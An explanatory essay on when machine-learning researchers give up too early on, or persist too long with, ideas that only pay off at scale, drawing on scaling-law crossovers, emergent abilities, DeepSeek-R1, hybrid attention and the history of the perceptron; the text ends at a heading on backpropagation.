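# Giving Up Too Early or Persisting Too Long with Research Ideas That Need Scale

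## What are the two mistakes, and why are they hard to tell apart?

Machine-learning researchers try most new ideas on small models first, because nobody can afford a full-size experiment for every idea. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a language model with 4 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours to turn a 671-billion-parameter language model into its reasoning model R1. Researchers therefore have to decide from small experiments which ideas to test at full size. This works badly for ideas that need scale, because their advantage is absent or invisible below some size. A researcher can drop such an idea too early, or spend years on small demonstrations that never carry over to anything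 larger.

*Scale* means the size of the model, the dataset and the computation in an experiment. DeepSeek's model has roughly 170,000 times as many parameters as the 4-million-parameter model. A *toy setting* is a deliberately small or artificial experiment. The usual example is training a network to recognize the digits 0 to 9 in MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten images. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, an essay for AI safety researchers, comes with code that trains 256 digit classifiers in 15 seconds.

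A *test at scale* is a trial on models and tasks close in size and kind to those the idea is meant for, such as DeepSeek's runs on its 671-billion-parameter model. A result *transfers* when it still holds in a larger or more realistic setting. The MNIST essay gives a clear example. Two researchers trained a digit classifier to give almost the same outputs as a network that had never seen certain digits. The classifier could still relearn those digits much more easily than that network could learn them, so the training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Their team then got essentially the same result in experiments on language models.

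*Premature abandonment* is dropping a sound idea on evidence too weak to count against it. For example, a team adds a feature to a model, trains on a tenth of the data, sees the score fall and deletes the feature, even though it would have raised the score on the full data. *Prolonged incubation* is continuing to develop an idea in toy settings without a test that could show whether it transfers. An example is a group that improves an image method on MNIST for five years, beating its own record every year, but never trains it on photographs.

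The downside of giving up or persisting depends on whether the idea passed its toy test and whether it would work at scale if somebody built it competently.

| | The idea works at scale | The idea does not work at scale |
|---|---|---|
| **It passed the toy test** | The price of both tests. Each extra year in the toy setting delays a working method. | One large run, if somebody tests it at scale. If nobody does, prolonged incubation: years of work on something that never transfers. |
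| **It failed the toy test** | Premature abandonment, if the researcher stops: the whole benefit of the method. | The price of the toy test, if the researcher stops. If she persists, more years or several large runs. |

The researcher knows how her idea did in toy tests (her row), but not whether it works at scale (her column). Finding out requires the expensive large-scale test that toy tests are meant to avoid. In the bottom row, where toy results are poor, a researcher who insists that her idea only needs more scale may be rescuing a good method or wasting five years, and her toy results look the same either way. In the top row, she also can't tell whether the idea will work at scale, but the uncertainty is more comfortable because good toy results give her papers to publish and no reason to stop.

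Persisting too long is also easier to notice than giving up too early, because a failed large run appears in someone's budget, while there is no record of the benefit lost when a method is never built.

### Two routes to premature abandonment

The simplest way to lose a good idea is to judge it by a small test when its advantage appears only at scale. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) added each film's genre to the training text of a language model that recommends films. They then varied the amount of training data and measured how often the right film appeared among the model's top ten suggestions. Adding genres made the recommendations worse when there was little data but clearly better when the model trained on all of it.

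A team with only the small run would have dropped the genres and felt justified, because the extra text also makes the model slower to respond. Making the small test somewhat bigger would not have solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that different kinds of change give different signals at small sizes, so nobody could have known beforehand how much data would be enough. They chose this case because it misleads, so it shows that small tests can mislead but not how often they do.

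A researcher can also wrongly reject an idea after testing it at large scale, by blaming the idea for problems caused by an immature implementation. MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, came close to doing this with linear attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. Full attention compares every word with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention reduces the computation by keeping a running summary of fixed size instead. A hybrid model uses some layers of each kind.

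MiniMax's small hybrid models matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, but the company went back to full attention for its M2 model. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led the first stage of M2's training, writes that at larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must chain several facts together. The benchmarks had missed this weakness. He also describes numerical precision problems that had surfaced only during a later stage of training on an earlier model. The software for linear attention was much less mature than the software for full attention, although he thought those problems could be solved. His team had built a new measure of the multi-hop weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on that measure, but they had not yet checked whether the improvement held at a larger size.

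Meanwhile, other people's verdicts on the same idea kept changing. In July 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) reported good results on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, left open whether these would hold above 10 billion, and cited an earlier MiniMax model as proof that hybrids scale. By November, LMSYS (2025), a research organisation, was describing how MiniMax's parity at small scale had hidden deep deficits. Then Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Three of every four of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*).

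Moonshot's mechanism differs from the one MiniMax tried, so K3 is good evidence that hybrids can work in a very large model but weak evidence that MiniMax's version would have. MiniMax never gave up on more efficient attention. Sun wrote that the company was still working on it, and MiniMax later gave its M3 model sparse attention, a different way to save compute. If it had dropped the whole line of work after M2, the decision would have looked rigorous because it rested on a large test. The table above has no cell for a botched test at scale, which puts the idea in the wrong column.

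### Four explanations of a failed test

A test can fail because the idea is wrong, the test was too small, the implementation was poor, or the measure was the wrong one.

Poor implementation is the most mundane of these and probably the one researchers most often forget. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, reports a run on brain recordings whose score made the approach look bad. An audit found two programming errors: duplicate recordings in the data split, and an average taken at the wrong step of the calculation. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The cause was one needlessly large matrix, and once it was replaced, the method beat the baseline by a significant margin.

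It can also be hard to tell whether an idea failed because the model was too small or because it was badly tuned. Before training, a researcher has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues tried settings at random and found that 7.9% came close to the best achievable result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of hitting a good one on the small model and about a 73% chance on the larger one. This makes the smaller test easier to get wrong. Tuning can even reverse a comparison. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) shows two tuning procedures that lead to contradictory conclusions for the same task and the same training algorithms.

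*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks only models with large training budgets score above random chance. A real improvement to a small model can leave its score on such a benchmark unchanged. The choice of measure may also explain part of the disagreement over hybrid attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found that hybrids consistently beat full attention on training loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Sun's complaint was about multi-hop reasoning, so both findings can be true.

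DeepSeek's early work on R1 shows how little one can conclude from a failure alone. The work used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out solutions to problems, a checker marks the final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. DeepSeek first tried this on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. As the solutions grew longer, the small models began to repeat themselves. A team without a larger model could have reported that reinforcement learning does not teach a model to reason, and abandoned the idea.

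DeepSeek then tried the method on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it worked on all three. The largest, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 competition, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model with the same base scored 39.2%. These results rule out the first explanation. DeepSeek settled on the second and advised other researchers to test the method on sufficiently large models.

But the same paper reports a success at 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and raised its score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists later models of the same size that other groups also trained by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, with scores of 36.7%, 43.3% and 56.4%. So 7 billion parameters can be enough. The first small models may have learned too little mathematics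 before reinforcement learning, or the early training recipe may have been poor. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

The measure may also be unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several small models whose developers had claimed gains from reinforcement learning. The developers of one had reported gains of 10–15% on competition problems, including AIME, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model. A measure noisy enough to show a false gain can also hide a real one. Most likely, the size the method needs depends on what the base model has already learned. If so, DeepSeek's first two models were too small, but not all 7-billion-parameter models are. Reaching even this tentative conclusion took several more experiments by several groups.

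### Why nobody can count the mistakes

Nobody knows how often researchers make either mistake, because most cases are never recorded. A team that rejects an idea after a small test has no reason to run a large one. Chen and colleagues could see the error in the film example only because they ran the full training anyway. Researchers usually don't, so they can't tell the ideas they wrongly abandoned from the ones they were right to abandon.

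Researchers know about the decades when neural networks were neglected because neural networks came back. Drawing conclusions only from ideas that lasted long enough to be visible is survivorship bias, and it can hide how many good ideas were abandoned. Suppose 100 ideas fail their toy tests, 20 of them would have worked at scale, and researchers later retest five at random. On average, they revive one idea. If only five of the 100 would have worked and researchers retest 20 at random, they also revive one on average. Counting revivals would not distinguish these cases, even though the first has four times as many good ideas among the rejects.

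In practice, people retest the ideas they never stopped believing in, so the retested ideas aren't a random sample either. The believers who turn out to be wrong also leave few records. A celebrated revival is therefore weak evidence for persistence, because nobody knows how many equally stubborn people failed.

The MNIST essay describes an ordinary case of giving up on an idea, the kind that usually goes uncounted. In 2022 its author heard of a research programme that aimed to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its operations from the ground up. (Researchers later disagreed about when to quit working on sparse autoencoders, which belong to the same broad effort.) The author reasoned that a small digit classifier might predict well without containing a satisfying algorithm to find, supposed that the same was true of language models, and never pursued the programme.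 That may have been a good decision, but it wasn't based on an experiment, and no experiment is likely to show whether it was right.

### The omniscaling rule

That decision applied a rule. According to the essay, a method that will scale up to powerful future AI "should also scale down to MNIST". Good ideas "omniscale", meaning they work across all model sizes, subject areas and ways of training. A researcher following the rule first asks whether the idea applies to MNIST, and drops it if it does not. If it does, the researcher runs the experiment and drops the idea if the experiment fails. Passing only justifies a more realistic test.

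There is a decent case for this rule. Digit experiments take very little compute, so a researcher can test many ideas quickly, and the rule filters out tricks that depend on quirks of current language models. It also worked well for the essay's author. Gradient routing, a method for confining what a network learns from particular data to chosen parts of the network, first worked on MNIST within hours of being conceived.

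The essay's main evidence is a list of important results that MNIST experiments helped to establish, including dropout, the Adam optimiser and generative adversarial networks. The list includes only good ideas that passed the test. To show that the rule works as a filter, we would need to know how many good ideas fail on MNIST, but researchers who follow the rule discard those ideas.

The author does not really dispute this, and one heading in the essay reads "The omniscaling assumption is false". The essay argues that effective learning exploits the structure of a particular domain. Language models draw on the sparseness, discreteness and diversity of natural language, none of which MNIST has. Some properties worth studying, such as introspection, appear only in sufficiently large systems. The essay still recommends the rule as a flawed habit of mind that helps in choosing projects, and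 it warns against staying too long in any toy setting. The author suspects that some of the celebrated MNIST results went wrong in that way.

A commenter under the essay is harsher about testing ideas on MNIST. The commenter argues that logistic regression, a very simple statistical method, can already solve MNIST, so a researcher who filters by it will make both mistakes, discarding many good ideas that start to work only on harder data and keeping others that work only on very easy data. The essay's closing advice, to work out what structure a method exploits and check whether the test contains it, holds up better than its rule. If a method relies on some property of language that digits lack, its failure on digits is no evidence against it.

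## How can an idea that loses small tests win large ones?

A test can contain the right structure and still mislead because it is too small. This happens when an idea starts behind its rival but improves faster with scale, or when it relies on an ability that small models don't have.

### Crossing curves

As developers spend more computation on training a language model, its loss in predicting text falls in a regular way. Some of the loss never goes away, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. The rest is the *reducible loss*, and it roughly follows a power law:

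reducible loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the training computation, counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The constant a sets how high the curve sits, and the exponent b sets how steeply it falls. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by about 11%. If b is 0.07, it cuts it by about 15%. (Reinforcement learning seems to behave differently: *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits it with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling.)

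The value of a depends on the unit used to count computation. A convenient choice is to count in multiples of a base amount, as *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) does. Suppose a researcher's small test uses 10¹⁷ FLOP, and let x be C divided by 10¹⁷. At the small test x equals 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the reducible loss is a, whatever the value of b. A small test therefore mostly measures a, while b determines how the loss changes far from that scale.

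Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of x⁻⁰·⁰⁵ and a new one has 1.2x⁻⁰·⁰⁷, which has a worse constant but a better exponent. The table also gives the new method's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to match the old method's loss. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more computation than the old one to reach the same loss.

| Old method's computation (FLOP) | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss, same computation | Compute-equivalent gain |
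|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.000 | 1.200 | 0.07 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.708 | 0.740 | 0.53 |
| 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.634 | 0.634 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 0.501 | 0.456 | 3.8 |

In the small test, the new method is 20% worse than the old one, and it would need about 13.5 times as much computation to match the old method's result. When both methods get a thousand times more computation, the new one is still behind. The curves cross near 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 9,000 times the size of the original test, and at 10²³ FLOP the new method is 9% better.

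A researcher might try to detect the better exponent by running the test at two sizes. Doubling the computation narrows the gap from 20% to about 18%, which she could easily attribute to luck, since two runs of the same method also differ a little. Increasing it tenfold narrows the gap to just under 15%, which is more encouraging, but the method still loses at both sizes.

Crossings also happen in practice. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, measured several, which he calls "scaling law crossovers". One experiment compared a constant learning rate with one that shrinks as the model gets wider. The two gave nearly the same results up to a width of 1,024, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead. Beyond that width the shrinking rate did better, and its lead grew as the model got wider.

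In another, he combined three changes to a standard model: a different activation function with a wider layer, stronger weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero), and a step that rescales each update to a standard size. The modified model did better than the standard one in small tests, but worse beyond 2–3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To see whether small runs would have predicted this, Xiao fitted power laws to five runs of each version, none larger than 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fits predicted a crossing, but at 4–5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than ten times the compute at which it happened.

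Real curves can bend in ways the simple example doesn't show. Xiao traced the learning-rate crossing to a poor rule for adjusting the rate as models grow, but he could not explain the other crossing, which may also be a tuning problem. Whatever the cause, someone deciding what to build would still face a reversed ranking.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how often researchers find a better exponent. The paper aimed to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given performance in language modelling by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

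They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component at a time to measure what it contributes. They used a Transformer, the design behind current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach a fixed loss. The compute-equivalent gain was 1.17 for a newer activation function, 1.44 for a newer way to represent each word's position, and 1.87 for a better normalisation step. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

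These gains did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to get an early-style "Retro" Transformer. The separate gains, multiplied together, implied that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest an analogy with a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. Even including the move from older networks to Transformers, the total gain at this size was 7.9-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

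Gundlach and colleagues then looked at how the gains change with scale. They trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and Transformers at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. The LSTM, a leading design for language before Transformers, reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. A Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier words directly. The fitted power laws had exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

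The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4, which is easy to reach, and 29 at a stricter 2.5. Extrapolated to the computation that developers typically used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the gain is about 77. A small test would therefore show a useful improvement but greatly understate the Transformer's advantage at larger scale.

Most of the other changes gave about the same gain at every size. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. Replacing SGD, an older optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters during training), with AdamW did not change the exponent much either. Because the whole bundle barely changed the exponent, Gundlach and colleagues inferred that no single component changes it much. They did not run every component at every size.

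The other exception they identify is a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. The "Kaplan" rule of 2020 put most extra computation into larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increased model size and data equally. By their calculation, the two rules converge in efficiency as computation grows within the range Kaplan's team tested, then diverge at larger scales, so the Kaplan rule looked fine in the team's own tests.

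The main weakness of this evidence is that the experiments were small. No model had more than about 29 million parameters, and the fits rest on runs with a tiny fraction of the compute that developers use. The growth of the gain from 7.9 to 29 was measured, but the 77 is an extrapolation from it. So is the total gain of 3,360 since 2012, which Gundlach and colleagues got for the typical large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Making the difference between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, while holding the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that far less is known about how to tune large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

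The Transformer was also ahead at both thresholds, so this is a case of a growing lead rather than a reversal. The two fitted lines meet only if extended backwards to roughly 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest computation in the fit. Nobody would have rejected the Transformer because of these tests, but someone could have badly underrated it. Gundlach and colleagues mention that some algorithms might do harm at small scale and help at large scale, but they did not find any.

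They were unlikely to find one, because they tested only changes that the field had already adopted. We learn from their result that most successful ideas help by a constant factor, but we learn little about the rejected ones.

Later work suggests that exponents change more often than the ablations imply. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word. Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant gain of 2, a figure they took from other people's estimates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ greatly in size, but in both studies the gain grows with computation.

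Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found something similar when they added layers to a Transformer partway through training. The compute-equivalent gain over a standard Transformer was 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. To test their prediction, they trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of any run in the fit, and its result fell on the predicted curve. This is much better evidence than an extrapolation from 29 million parameters, although the 10²⁵ projection still assumes thousands of times more compute than their largest run used.

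Most measured changes give roughly the same gain at every size, so an idea that loses a small test will probably lose large ones too. But the gains from a few changes grow with size, and two of these, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, together account for 88% of the progress in the extrapolation to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Abilities that small models lack

An idea that needs scale doesn't have to follow a smooth curve. Some methods work by putting an ability of the model to use, and they can do nothing until the model has it. A method that asks a model to argue a case, criticise an answer or follow a page of instructions has nothing to work with in a model that can do none of these things. (Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other, is one such method.)

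Suppose a model criticises its own answers and tries again whenever it finds fault. It gets 60% of its answers right, on the first try and on any retry. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones and rejects half of each, it replaces as many right answers with wrong ones as it repairs, and the score stays at 60%. If it rejects 70% of its wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, the score rises to 72%. The gain is proportional to the difference between the two rejection rates, so while they are equal, better prompts and more rounds of criticism will not help.

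Reinforcement learning also has a prerequisite of this kind. Forethought notes that a model must succeed at a certain rate before there is anything to reinforce. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and one attempt in ten succeeds, about 81% of problems produce at least one success to learn from. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, about 0.16% do. A low success rate may partly explain why DeepSeek's first attempts on small models failed.

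A missing prerequisite is harder to detect than crossing curves. When curves cross, the losing method narrows the gap as the tests get bigger, so researchers can extrapolate the trend. A method that lacks its prerequisite may show no trend, with zero improvement on one model after another, just as it would if the idea were worthless.

The best-known example, from 2022, is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to write out its reasoning before answering. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this kind of reasoning emerged at 100 billion parameters, and arithmetic from a few worked examples at 13 billion. Someone who tried chain-of-thought prompting on a 1-billion-parameter model of that period would probably have concluded that it was useless.

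These numbers are specific to the models of the time. After R1, other groups trained 7-billion-parameter models that write out solutions to competition mathematics problems. So a researcher can't look up the size at which an ability appears and plan a test around it.

### Are the thresholds real?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such abilities *emergent*, meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the sudden jumps may come from how researchers measure performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a measure such as exact match, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer, can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

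Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right independently, and only a perfect answer counts. A model that gets 50% of the parts right will score about 0.1%, one that gets 70% right will score about 3%, and one that gets 90% right will score about 35%. Accuracy on each part rose in equal steps, but the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. A researcher who had measured accuracy on the individual parts would have seen steady progress.

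Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that researchers can predict some abilities, but not others, by measuring the underlying skill in small models and extrapolating. Where this works, prerequisites are much less of a problem. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss on its training text falls below a certain level, even when the abilities are measured on a smooth scale. A threshold in loss rather than size would also fit the mixed results of reinforcement learning at 7 billion parameters.

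In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. They tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct next item, which is a smooth measure, so the scoring could not create a jump. The probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

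At the same moment, some of the model's attention heads (the units that set how much weight each earlier word gets) went from weighting all the words about equally to concentrating on the right ones. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted these attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the later performance. This is strong evidence that something inside the model had really changed.

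Chance differences between runs can also make a gradual effect of size look like a sharp threshold. All ten runs learned the repetition task at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did, depending on the random start. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in other tasks. The probability that a run succeeds rises smoothly with size, while each run tends either to succeed or to fail. If 10% of small runs and 90% of large runs acquire an ability, a researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a sharp threshold. The larger model may also fail by chance, leading her to blame her idea.

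*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a further objection. The abilities that people call emergent may arise because larger models get better at using the examples in a prompt and additional training teaches them to follow instructions. That would make the abilities less mysterious, but a method that needs them still would not work on a model that lacks them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps. That seems right. But the skills that Baherwani and colleagues studied are far simpler than criticising an argument, so it is still a guess that complex abilities appear as abruptly.

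Even where the objection is right, it supports relying on the small test less than one might expect. A method that uses a model's criticism may need the whole criticism to be right, because one false step can make the criticism useless. For that method, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one, even if the parts improve smoothly. The smooth measure is still useful because it can show that a model is getting closer to the point where the method would start to work.

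### Advantages that shrink

The same mathematics also allows an idea to win small tests and lose large ones. If the new idea in the worked example were instead the method with the better constant and the worse exponent, it would win by a wide margin at 10¹⁷ FLOP, still be ahead at 10²⁰, and lose at 10²³. Researchers are tempted to keep developing an idea like this for a long time because it succeeds in every toy test.

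An idea tends to lose small tests and win large ones when the competing method supplies something that a larger model would learn unaided. For example, developers usually filter out low-quality web pages before they train a language model, and this clearly helps small models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether it still helps when there is plenty of computation and little data. They made five filtered versions of a web text sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained models of various sizes on each for as long as training was useful.

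As computation increased, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. It looked unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters with a model of 15 million parameters, but it beat all five with models of 330 million parameters or more, if they were trained long enough.

To find out how large models handle bad text, Mohri and colleagues then added extra documents with the words in each one shuffled. This harmed the smallest model, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most amounts of shuffled text than with none. Their explanation is that a larger model can distinguish shuffled text from real text and still learn something from the shuffled text, such as that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together, while the small model is only hindered by it and so benefits from cleaner data.

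Part of the reversal, though, comes from repeating data. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so a long training run must repeat them many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studied models trained on images and text, attributes a similar reversal to this repetition, because good examples lose their value when a model has seen them dozens of times. A developer with an endless supply of good text would not have this problem. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, dropping the filter might start to improve results at around 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought puts current training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, so filtering looks likely to remain the better choice for some time.

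A shrinking advantage can also be an artefact of tuning. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared ten optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The best of the newer ones trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Anyone extending that trend would expect the benefit to vanish at commercially important sizes.

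*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes this. It used different rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow, and found that the newer optimisers kept a fairly stable advantage up to 1.4 billion parameters. It also found that small departures from the best rules waste enough computation to hide real differences between optimisers. A poor rule does more damage the further a model is from the size used for tuning, so a sound method can appear to lose its advantage as models grow. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the advantage lasts in models hundreds of times larger.

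## Were neural networks abandoned because they were tested too early?

Neural networks are the most famous idea that researchers supposedly gave up on too early. In the usual story, Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine in the 1950s, two critics proved it could not work, funding went elsewhere, and the field lost decades until faster computers showed he had been right. If this story is true, it is the best argument for patience with ideas that fail small tests.

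It is partly true that neural networks were abandoned because they were tested too early, since they needed far more computation than anyone had in 1969. But Rosenblatt's machines also lacked a good way to train their inner layers, and his critics had their own arguments about scale. A bigger test at the time would probably have failed.

### What the perceptron could do

Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the *perceptron* in 1958. It contains many simple units, each of which takes input from a few points of an image and outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold:

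w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ > θ

Here the φs are the units' outputs, the ws are the weights and θ is the threshold. In the version that Rosenblatt's group studied most, random wiring fixed what each unit responded to, and only the weights changed during training. The training rule raised the weights of the active units when the machine wrongly answered "no" and lowered them when it wrongly answered "yes". LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, describes the weights as motorised potentiometers, which are electrical dials turned by small motors.

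A theorem guarantees that this rule finds correct weights after a limited number of corrections, if correct weights exist. The theorem does not establish whether such weights exist for a given task, and the critics focused on this gap.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), the MIT AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied how large a perceptron's units have to become as the image grows. In a popular version of the story, they killed neural networks by showing that a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. This is a poor summary of the book, because a perceptron can compute exclusive or if one of its units receives both inputs.

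Exclusive or is the smallest case of *parity*, the question of whether an odd number of points is on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its units takes input from every point in the image. For an image of 20 by 20 points, that unit needs 400 inputs, which defeats the design's purpose of combining many small pieces of local evidence.

They proved a similar result about whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose each unit covers only a small region, and take a long figure in two separate pieces. Redrawing its left end joins the pieces, and so does redrawing its right end, but redrawing both ends separates them again. For the perceptron to classify both joined figures correctly, each change alone must push the total above the threshold. Because no unit covers both ends, making both changes pushes the total higher still,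 so the perceptron wrongly answers that the last figure is connected, however many such units it has.

Training also scaled badly. Liu, who explains the book's mathematics for modern readers, derives from its results that the training rule needs at least 2ⁿ/n corrections to learn parity on n points. That is about 52,000 corrections for 20 points and about 10²⁸ for 100, so a demonstration on a handful of points would not have revealed the problem.

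So the critics were warning about the same gap between small and large tests that the perceptron's defenders later blamed for its rejection. Minsky and Papert saw no good in experiments that ignored limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up to a usable size". They also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had tried such machines, which did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones. Making the systems larger and running them longer usually did not help much. If this is accurate, people had already tested the 1960s perceptron at more than one size, and the results were what one would expect from a bad idea.

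The theorems do not cover networks that learn what their inner units should respond to. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could in principle compute anything, since one can build a computer out of threshold units. Their doubt about extending the work to such networks was, in their words, "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they described confirming or rejecting that judgment as an important research problem. Liu notes that the book contains no experiments. Readers who took it as a proof against all neural networks were relying on this intuitive judgment, the weakest part of the book.

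The theorems also concern exact answers to questions chosen to be hard. A machine that reads handwritten digits doesn't have to compute parity, and it is useful even if it makes some mistakes. In his *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), Minsky complained that worst-case theories of computation emphasise difficulties that rarely arise in practice, because the functions people care about tend to be built from simpler ones. He was defending his own theory of the mind, but the argument works just as well against using the 1969 theorems to predict how neural networks would do on ordinary images.

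### Why the money went elsewhere

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to see Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as decisive evidence against neural networks. According to the "official history", Minsky and Papert had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this reading prevailed because of the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules and symbols. Symbolic AI had become an established field with its own funding and authority, and at the time people could reasonably interpret the technical results in more than one way. Researchers rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

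Funding was part of the reason. Rosenblatt's support came largely from ONR, while symbolic AI had the backing of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an unsigned online history, reports that Olazaran quotes an ONR director on how much larger ARPA's support was. Funders were choosing between two programmes, and symbolic AI was producing better demonstrations, so a funder could have preferred it without believing that anybody had refuted neural networks.

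Minsky, the best-known critic of neural networks, gives a similar explanation in his 1988 report. He writes that symbolic methods developed so quickly in the early days of computers that neural networks were soon outclassed, and that experiments with networks needed "prodigious amounts of computation" that had only recently become available. He adds that there were also more fundamental reasons.

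The rejection was premature in one respect, because disappointing results with one-layer machines and an intuition about deeper ones were too little evidence for giving up on the deeper ones. But building a bigger perceptron would not have been enough to resolve the uncertainty, because researchers lacked a method for training deeper networks.

### Backpropagation and the 1988 epilogue

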